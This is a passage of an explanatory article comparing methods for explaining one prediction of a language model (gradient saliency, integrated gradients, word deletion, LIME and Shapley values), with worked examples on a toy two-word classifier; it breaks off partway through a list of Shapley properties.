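# Explaining a single prediction of a language model: saliency maps, input perturbation and influence functions compared

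## What does it mean to explain one prediction?

A neural language model turns text into numbers, such as the probability that a film review is negative, or the probability of each word that could come next. It computes these numbers using millions or billions of learned parameters, and a person can't tell why a particular review got its label by reading them. Methods for explaining a single prediction instead identify something a person can inspect. Gradient saliency maps and perturbation methods identify words in the input, while influence functions identify examples in the training data.

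Saliency maps came to natural language processing (NLP) from computer vision, where they mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Influence functions come from robust statistics and date back to around 1980. *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, a three-hour tutorial by Wallace, Gardner and Singh at EMNLP 2020, a large NLP conference, covered both alongside input perturbations. Its examples ranged from text classifiers to BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an early text generator. Most interpretation methods at the time dealt with classification, and the tutorial listed explaining richer outputs, such as translations, as an open problem.

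### From text to probabilities

Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It splits a review into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and looks up an embedding for each token: the list of numbers by which the model represents that token at its input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted gradient saliency from vision to text and used 60 numbers per word in their sentiment classifiers. The network's layers combine the embeddings, so that the numbers for one word come to depend on its neighbours, and finish with one score for each label. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

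p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

A model that writes text runs the same computation with a much longer list of labels, one for each token in its vocabulary. It assigns each token a probability, adds one token to the text, and repeats the computation.

Training measures error with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to a stated answer. The loss is most often the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gets 0.1. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write a training example as z = (x, y), an input with its label, and the model's parameters as θ. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss over all n examples, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

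A gradient measures how fast an output or a loss changes when a quantity it depends on changes very slightly. In training, the text stays fixed, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ shows which way to adjust each one. For a saliency map, the parameters stay fixed and the embeddings vary, so the gradient with respect to the input x shows how sensitive the output is to each word. Influence functions also use gradients with respect to the parameters, relating the gradient for the prediction being explained to the gradient for each training example.

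A tiny change in an embedding almost never turns "negative" into "positive", so one has to take the gradient of some number behind the label rather than of the label itself. Joachim Wagner, in a written summary of the tutorial, calls the training loss a suitable choice. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) uses the model's output and explicitly not the loss, and Li and colleagues define saliency on the score of one class. It helps to know which of these a saliency map uses before comparing it with another, because the loss also depends on the scores of the other labels, and the two maps may rank the words differently.

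### Words or training examples

A prediction depends on the text x and on the parameters θ, which in turn depend on the training data. We can therefore look for a reason in the input or in the training data. Koh and Liang observed that earlier work had explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction, and they asked where the model came from. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides much of the field the same way, into methods that find the responsible parts of the input and methods that find the responsible training examples.

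Suppose a classifier labels the review "Wooden acting, but I would watch it again" as negative. A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive the score for "negative" is to a very small change in each word's embedding. A perturbation method changes the text itself, for instance by deleting "wooden", and runs the model again to measure how the score changes. An influence function estimates how the prediction would differ if a particular review had been left out of the training data. The most influential training reviews might include other negative reviews that contain "wooden", or a review with the wrong label.

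A single review in a large training set usually has little effect on the model's overall behaviour, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) acknowledges. But it is still interesting to know which training examples had the largest effect on the prediction for a particular input.

The answers can complement each other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another did decently when they saw only the second sentence. Word highlights might show a telltale word in that sentence, and influential training examples might show which sentence pairs led the model to connect that word with the label.

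Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, also look for explanations in the model's internal components, such as single neurons. They argue that the same few techniques recur wherever one looks: perturbing something, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear approximation. On this view, deleting a word and running the model again is the same technique as deleting a training example and training the model again, though retraining takes far more computation.

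### Probing, test sets and causes

Lyu and colleagues distinguish why a model made a prediction from what knowledge it encodes. Researchers often study encoded knowledge by probing, which means training a small classifier on the network's internal representations and checking whether it can recover a property such as the tense of a sentence. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain that information, but the model does not necessarily use it to make predictions. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded tense and number although neither was related to the task's labels.

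A test on a whole dataset, such as a challenge set full of negations, can show that a classifier gets many negations wrong, but not why it made any particular error. An explanation of one prediction is local, so it covers this review and may not hold for the next.

Researchers disagree about how causal such explanations are. Lyu and colleagues treat "why this prediction?" as a causal question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys methods that split a prediction into one contribution per input feature. It argues that most of these methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and count as causal only under assumptions that few researchers state. For text, a limited causal reading seems safe. Deleting "wooden" and running the model again shows what this model does with the shortened review, but not what it would have done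 if the reviewer had liked the acting, since the reviewer would then have written other words too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

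Lyu and colleagues use two extremes to illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but not at all plausible. If we instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model. Real highlights are harder to judge. If they mark "the" and "a" in a review but not "awesome", the highlights may be wrong, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of some quirk in its training data.

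An explanation can help people make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

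Wallace and colleagues told their audience that there is "fundamentally no" ground truth researchers could use to check which words drove a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that anyone who could produce it would already understand the model and need no explanation. Annotators can mark the words that justify a label, but these are the words a person would rely on, so an explanation's agreement with them measures its plausibility to people.

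The phrase "ground truth" is ambiguous. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the true label from the features that influence the model's output, even where the model has learned the wrong relationship. Faithfulness concerns the features that influence the output. It is hard to measure on natural data because removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. They avoid this problem by using artificial black-and-white images, tables and time series whose parts can be removed cleanly.

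What counts as an explanation matters in practice because different methods can disagree about the same prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to one diabetes prediction by a neural network that used tabular patient data. SHAP, a perturbation method, counted the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, counted it as evidence for diabetes, and there is no known correct explanation to check either result against.

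Explanations can sometimes be partly checked. Influence functions estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining (training the model again without one example), so on a small model one can retrain and compare the estimate with the actual effect, as Koh and Liang did. For explanations in general, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against a pass-or-fail standard of faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

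### A model of two words

Some of the difficulty remains even when the whole model is in plain view. Consider a classifier whose input is at most two words, "not" and "good". Each word has a dial, n for "not" and g for "good", which runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The score for the label "negative" is

s = 3ng − 2g

| Text | n | g | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
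| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the label "positive" has a fixed score of 0, the softmax gives "negative" a probability of 0.12 for "good" and 0.73 for "not good". The numbers 3 and −2 serve as the parameters θ, which in a real model come from training. No text corresponds to a dial at 0.5, but in a real network a word's embedding can be scaled halfway towards a list of zeros. Gradients depend on these intermediate values because they measure the effect of a very small change, and a word is either in a text or not.

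The term 3ng makes the two words interact. Adding "not" to an empty text does not change the score, while adding it to "good" raises the score by 3. The effect of "good" also depends on whether "not" is present. Adding "good" to an empty text lowers the score by 2, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 1.

Trained networks also show such interactions. Li and colleagues plotted the internal representations of short phrases and found "not good" and "not nice" among the negative words. But "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so their network had not simply learned to reverse whatever follows "not", and the formula above oversimplifies. Sun and colleagues give a similar example with the sentence "the movie is fascinating". When "not" is added before the adjective, the phrase "not fascinating" contributes most to the prediction, rather than a single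 word.

Word highlights fit such cases badly. Jacovi and Goldberg trace them to what they call the linearity assumption, which holds that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They report it as a working assumption of the field and do not endorse it. The assumption is false in the two-word model. "Not" scores 0 on its own and "good" scores −2, so "not good" should score −2, but it scores 1. The 3-point difference comes from the combination, and a method that gives each word a single number has to assign those points to one or both words. Even the model's full formula does not settle how much of the final score is due to "not".

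## How do gradients score the words of an input?

Computing a gradient saliency map takes two passes through the network. The forward pass turns the embeddings into a score for each label, layer by layer. The backward pass starts from one of those scores and applies the chain rule of calculus to each layer in reverse order until it reaches the embeddings. This gives one derivative for every number in every embedding, which measures how fast the score would change if that number alone changed very slightly.

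In the two-word model, the score for "negative" is s = 3ng − 2g, and the text "not good" sets both dials, n for "not" and g for "good", to 1. The forward pass computes ng = 1 and then s = 3 − 2 = 1. In the backward pass, the score changes three times as fast as ng, and ng changes as fast as n when g is 1, so the gradient for "not" is 3. Because g appears in both terms, the gradient for "good" is 3n − 2 = 1.

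Training a network uses the same kind of backward pass, so existing software can already compute the gradient. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this takes one line of code in a common framework. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that computes saliency maps for any model written with the AllenNLP library. In one demonstration, BERT predicted the missing word in "The … rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the map highlighted "her" and "emergency". When a model produces several outputs for one text, such as a tag for each name in a sentence, the toolkit computes a separate map for each.

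### From many derivatives to one number per token

The usual argument for reading gradients as importance starts from a linear model, where each input has a fixed weight and a large weight means an important input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this to deep image classifiers by replacing the network with its tangent at one particular image:

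s_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient of s_c at x

They scored each pixel by the size of its entry in w. Pixels with large entries need to change least to affect the class score most. A colour pixel has three entries, and they kept the largest in magnitude.

Li and colleagues had a bigger version of the colour problem, because each word in their sentiment classifiers had 60 derivatives. If x_ij is the j-th of the d numbers in the embedding of token i, the common ways to reduce its derivatives to one score are:

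- L1 norm: Σ_j |∂s_c/∂x_ij|
- L2 norm: √( Σ_j (∂s_c/∂x_ij)² )
- mean: (1/d) Σ_j ∂s_c/∂x_ij

Researchers have used the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean to turn a token's derivatives into a single score, according to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The three can rank the same words differently. Suppose that embeddings have three numbers, and that one token has the derivatives (0.6, 0, 0) and another has (0.3, 0.3, −0.3). The L1 norm ranks the second token higher, 0.9 to 0.6. The L2 norm ranks the first higher, 0.60 to 0.52, because squaring gives more weight to a single large derivative. The mean also ranks the first higher, 0.2 to 0.1, but only because the second token's derivatives partly cancel.

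The two norms can't be negative, so they lose the gradient's sign. If the input to the two-word model is only "good", the gradient for that word is −2, because the word lowers the score for the label "negative". The norm of this gradient is 2, so a map would highlight "good" as important for "negative" without showing that it lowers the score.

Dropping the gradient's sign can make sense for images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can give gradients of opposite sign for the same label. Absolute values gave them clearer maps of ordinary photographs, but for handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the label. Word embeddings are more like the photographs. Raising the seventeenth number of an embedding doesn't make the text contain more or less of the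 word, so the sign of that derivative has no obvious meaning. The dials of the two-word model are an exception, because turning one up does mean more of the word.

### Which label, and which number behind it

Li and colleagues took gradients for the true label, while Simonyan and colleagues used the label with the highest score. The choice matters only when the classifier is wrong. In that case, the gradient for the true label shows which words the correct answer is sensitive to, which may be useful but doesn't explain the prediction. Wallace and colleagues' toolkit therefore treats the model's own output as the correct answer when it computes the loss.

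One also has to choose between the label's raw score (its logit), its probability and its loss. Marasović, in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a set of lecture slides, lists all three as options. Differentiating the softmax shows how the probability relates to the logits:

∇p_c = p_c (∇s_c − Σ_k p_k ∇s_k)

The sum inside the bracket is an average gradient over all labels. If a word such as "film" raises the scores for "positive" and "negative" equally fast, its gradient is nonzero for the logit but zero for the probability. Bastings and colleagues mention this kind of comparison between labels as an argument for using probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores, at least when generating a typical image for each class, because a probability can also rise when the other labels' scores fall. Probabilities seem better for explaining why the model chose one label rather than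 another.

Using the loss −log p_c instead of the probability p_c makes little difference. The gradient of the loss is −∇p_c / p_c, so for any one input both rank the tokens identically by either norm, and signed scores switch sign. In a classifier with two labels and a single score, the logit also gives the same ranking. For "not good", the gradients of the logit are 3 and 1, and those of the probability are 0.59 and 0.20, which have the same ratio.

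### Gradient times input

A model may be very sensitive to a word's embedding although the word contributed little to the prediction. Bastings and Filippova propose the term "sensitivity" for what the plain gradient measures and reserve "saliency" for the effect that the word had. To estimate this effect, gradient times input takes the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding:

score_i = Σ_j x_ij · ∂s_c/∂x_ij

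The product of gradient and embedding has a sign because it follows one direction, from the zero vector to the word's embedding. Smilkov and colleagues note that in a linear model, where y is a weighted sum of the inputs, weight times value is each input's contribution to y. They also note that, as a side effect, a black ball can never show up on the map if the image encodes black as 0, however much the classifier depends on it. A word whose embedding is close to zero would disappear from a text map for the same reason.

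In the two-word model both dials are at 1, so gradient times input gives "not" 3 and "good" 1. These add up to 4, but the score is only 1. Each number is correct for a single removal: without "not" the score falls by 3, from 1 to −2, and without "good" it falls by 1, from 1 to 0. But the interaction term 3ng vanishes in both cases, so both words get full credit for it. The tangent at "not good" is

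s ≈ 3n + g − 3

which is right for "not good", "not" and "good". For the empty text it gives −3, where the true score is 0, and this error of 3 is the excess in the sum.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A gradient can also change erratically between inputs that are nearly the same. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another so close that a person could not tell them apart. The classifier gave the correct label all the way, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input m times and averages the gradients:

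SmoothGrad(x) = (1/m) Σ_k ∇s_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

In "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise", noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies of an image made little visible difference. The paper compared maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images, and found SmoothGrad's more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. This is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are plausible. The paper acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw map might faithfully describe what the network does.

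*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a better argument for smoothing. It constructs a function of two numbers that stays close to their average but rises in small steps, depending on only one of them at a time. At (20, 11.9) the function is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), as if the second number were irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) the function is 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1). The gradient averaged over a wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which describes the function much better.

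*AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad's image maps to the random noise SmoothGrad adds, which can give samples values that no valid image could have. The text toolkit by Wallace and colleagues adds a little noise to every embedding, and the shifted embedding will almost never be that of a real word. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix the double counting in the two-word model. The gradients there are 3g and 3n − 2, and the random noise averages out of both, leaving 3 and 1.

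### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a review contains so many insults that the classifier gives the negative label a probability close to 1. Making one insult slightly weaker or stronger then barely changes that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even for words that clearly matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

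Probabilities saturate easily, meaning they barely change once they are near 0 or 1. With two labels, the gradient of the probability p includes a factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The gradient of a logit doesn't include this factor, but it can still be small if the outputs of earlier layers barely respond to changes in their inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up gradients over a whole path. They choose a baseline input x′ that stands for "no information", move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and collect the gradient along the way. For a model output F, the integrated gradient of the i-th input number is:

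IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. In the example with the flat section, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

This is no accident. Write x(α) for the point on the path at α. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

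dF(x(α))/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (x(α))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of all the IG_i on the right. The scores therefore add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness also holds for networks whose output has kinks.

For "not good" with the empty text as the baseline, both dials rise together from 0 to 1, so n = g = α. Over this path, the gradient for "not" is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for "good" is 3α − 2, which averages −0.5. The averages add up to 1, which is the score of "not good" (1) minus the score of the empty text (0). Applied to the probability instead of the score, the same calculation gives 0.36 for "not" and −0.13 for "good", which add up to the rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

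So "good" has a score of 1 under gradient times input and −0.5 under integrated gradients, and both calculations are correct. Gradient times input describes how the model behaves near "not good", where "not" is fully present and more "good" raises the model's score for "negative". Integrated gradients follows a path that also includes points where "not" is weak, and at those points more "good" lowers the model's score for "negative".

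Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. With their formula, the two scores for "not good" add up to 1 + 3/m, so 20 steps give 1.15 and 60 steps give 1.05. A single step gives 4, because one step from a zero baseline is gradient times input.

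### The choice of baseline and path

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros. They concede that this doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so that zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Bastings and colleagues list alternatives, such as the average embedding or the special tokens for an unknown or a masked word. The baseline can change the scores completely:

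| Method, for "not good" | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty text | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from "not" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from "good" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A word that is already in the baseline gets 0 because it doesn't change along the path. The last row adds up to 3 because "good" alone scores −2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey, gives a similar example with the function x₁x₂ and concludes that both sets of scores are valid, but for different comparisons. It suggests reporting the baseline along with the highlights.

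The survey also describes averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data. The researcher then doesn't have to justify a single baseline, but the result depends on which baselines are sampled. Averaging over the three baselines in the table gives "good" a score of about 0.17, so its sign changes again.

The scores also depend on the path from the empty text to the input. If we turn "good" all the way up before touching "not", "good" gets −2 and "not" gets 3. In the opposite order, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness doesn't even determine whether "good" counts for or against the label. The straight line gives the average of the two orders here, but it doesn't for every function.

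Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. One is that two inputs with identical roles and identical values should get identical scores. They argued that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Integrated gradients is therefore a natural choice if one accepts the axioms, but the axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

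The methods also disagree on real classifiers. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a film review classified by BERT. The token "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest by gradient times input, and one in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked actors' names to a label could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. More theory behind a method does not guarantee better scores, either. On the masked language models in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), gradient times input did worst, and both plain and integrated gradients did much better.

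### Are gradients faithful by construction?

There is a good case that gradients faithfully reflect how a model makes a prediction. A gradient is computed from the model itself, so it doesn't need a second model to imitate the first or a person to judge which words should matter. Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their internal parts differ. Bastings and Filippova add that gradients cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each position at one point in the computation, when those positions may already contain information from other words.

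*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues formally for gradient scores in classifiers with continuous inputs. It requires that a positive score mean a positive influence on the output, and it adds a second criterion for the sizes of the scores. It proves that any method meeting this second criterion either is equivalent to the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model.

However, the guarantee covers only infinitesimal changes, and the nearest other word is some distance away. The gradient at "wooden" may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the word is replaced with "wonderful" or deleted. Marasović lists this among the drawbacks, along with the assumption that straight-line distance between embeddings is the right measure of a small change. The L2 norm of the gradient, for instance, gives the rate of change in the steepest direction, but there may be no word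 in that direction.

Gradients carry some information about larger changes. The AllenNLP toolkit includes HotFlip, an attack that uses the tangent to look for word swaps that change the prediction. It changed the prediction for "I would recommend it to anyone!" from positive to negative by replacing "anyone" with "inadequate". But HotFlip searches for swaps that work, so its successes don't show that the tangent is accurate for a typical swap.

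Li and colleagues reported a case where gradient scores failed. On "I hate the movie", the gradients of all three of their networks were largest for "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", almost all of the simplest network's high scores were in the second clause. Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative, and it labelled the second clause alone positive with high confidence, so the first clause must have determined the negative label. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

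Integrated gradients cover a larger range than the plain gradient, but the path runs through blends of embeddings that did not occur in the model's training. Like all gradient methods, they also require access to the model's internals, so nobody can compute them for a model that returns only text. They still give each word a single number, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs. Bastings and Filippova mention an extension that also scores pairs of words. For the two-word model, an accurate account would be 0 for "not", −2 for "good" and 3 for the pair. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and a 200-word review already has 19,900.

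## What do word deletion and LIME learn by changing the input?

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a word's embedding, but nobody can make such a change by editing the text. Perturbation methods make a real edit, such as deleting a word, and run the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did this with sentiment classifiers in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). Li and Jurafsky, who had worked on the 2015 paper that brought gradient saliency to text, now criticized the method for assuming that a model's score is a linear combination of its input features.

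### Deleting one word at a time

Word deletion scores word i of a text x by how much the model's confidence in a label c falls without it:

score_i = p(c | x) − p(c | x without word i)

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each shortened copy. Li and colleagues used the relative change in the loss L = −log p(c) instead of the probability:

score_i = (L(x without word i) − L(x)) / L(x)

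Their paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its results follow this version. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the word scores 3.8. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is just as large but scores only 1.4, because the loss started higher. An average over many texts, such as the score of 104 for "masterpiece" in their most accurate network, may therefore depend heavily on a few texts on which the network was very confident.

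They took c to be the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that pushed the network towards a mistake. Deleting "skip" from the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" removed 83% of the loss. Using the correct label helps to find errors, but explaining the prediction itself requires the label that the model chose.

For "not good" in the two-word model, word deletion assigns 3 to "not" and 1 to "good". Gradient times input gave the same values only because this model's score is linear in each input. In a real network, the two methods usually give different values.

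The scores for "not good" again add up to too much, but word deletion can also give totals that are too low. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a score of 2 if a review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, deleting either one changes nothing, so both words score 0. Deleting both would lower the classifier's score from 2 to 0. Word deletion misses the effect of words when either one alone is enough to produce the same score, much as a plain gradient fails when a probability saturates.

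One remedy is to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. A 20-word sentence already has about a million possible sets, so Li and colleagues trained a second network to choose the words, with a larger reward the fewer it removed. On hotel reviews it picked out phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service, though for one of their two classifiers it sometimes also removed passages about other aspects. (Input reduction goes the other way and removes the words that matter least.)

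### LIME fits a line to many deletions

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes several words at a time and works out each word's share by regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier. For text it works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many words to delete, and then which ones. Record the choice as a mask z, a list with a 1 for every word that stays and a 0 for every word that goes.
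2. Run the model on the shortened copy and record f(z), the probability of the label being explained.
3. Give the copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Repeat this for N copies.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = b + Σ a_i z_i by minimizing Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with at most K of the a_i different from zero.
6. Report each a_i as the score of word i.

Limiting the explanation to K words keeps it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K words with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit weights for those words by ordinary least squares.

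Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default settings of the public software. It makes 5,000 copies and weights them by

π(z) = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of words kept) and ν = 0.25

LIME gives a copy missing a tenth of its words a weight of 0.98, one missing half 0.50, and one missing nine tenths 0.02. Its explanations are therefore only loosely "local", since a text missing half its words still counts half as much as the original. LIME also deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if a review contains "not good" in one sentence and "good value" in another, "good" gets a single score for both.

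### The size of the neighbourhood

With only two words, one can run all four copies of "not good" and do the regression by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each deleted word multiply a copy's weight by w:

| Copy | Weight | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | w | 0 |
| "good" | w | −2 |
| (empty) | w² | 0 |

Under these weights, each word's coefficient is a weighted average of its effects with and without the other word (3 and 0 for "not", 1 and −2 for "good"), and the effect without the other word counts w times as much. The coefficients are

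a_not = 3 / (1 + w)  and  a_good = (1 − 2w) / (1 + w)

| Setting | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (all copies count equally) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| w = 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| w = 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| w close to 0 (same as word deletion) | 3 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model and text. Changing only the neighbourhood setting moves "good" from evidence against "negative" to no evidence either way, and then to evidence for "negative".

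This also happens outside toy examples. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one text and found it negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of "no principled way" to choose ν, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. More samples don't help, since they would only make LIME's estimate more precise for the chosen ν.

A straight line also has to fit the model reasonably well near the text. At w = 1, the fitted line misses each of the four scores by 0.75, so it predicts 0.25 for "not good" instead of 1. At w = 0.25, it predicts 0.88 for "not good", but −1.92 for the empty text, where the true score is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even close to the text. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. This seems like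 good advice, because users can't tell from the highlights whether the line fits.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved guarantees about LIME for some simple models. For a linear model over weighted word counts, LIME's score for a word is approximately the model's weight times the word's value. Gradient times input also gives this product. For small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large LIME scores.

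### Can LIME expose a bad classifier?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important words they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most 10 words for any one review. LIME, also limited to 10 words, recovered over 90% of the words that each model used. A greedy procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect, as in the example of "awful" and "dreadful".

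A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned to use header words as a shortcut. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time, while a version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%. Judged by the newsgroup test set alone, the second version would have looked worse, with 88.6% against 94.0%.

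Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without training in machine learning could tell which classifier was better. They showed 100 crowd workers in each setting explanations of up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation. Most workers chose the better classifier. Both LIME and the greedy procedure were useful, but workers chose correctly more often with LIME. In another experiment, workers marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took each line of workers just under 11 minutes in total, after which the classifiers did clearly better on the web pages.

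This is good evidence that LIME can help people find a shortcut. But the newsgroup classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model, and it treated each post as an unordered set of words. Such a model ignores grammar, so a post with some words missing is a fairly ordinary input. A network that processes words in order may react to the gaps.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would give the scores certain desirable properties, and found the answer in game theory. A Shapley value divides the gains of a group among its members. For text, start with no words, add the words one at a time in random order, and note how much each word changes the score when it arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders:

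φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of words that exclude word i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The words in "not good" can be added in only two orders. Averaging each word's contribution over both orders gives 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "good", the same as integrated gradients from the empty text. For the review with "awful" and "dreadful", each word gets 1, so Shapley values divide between the two words the credit that word deletion misses.

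Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words.
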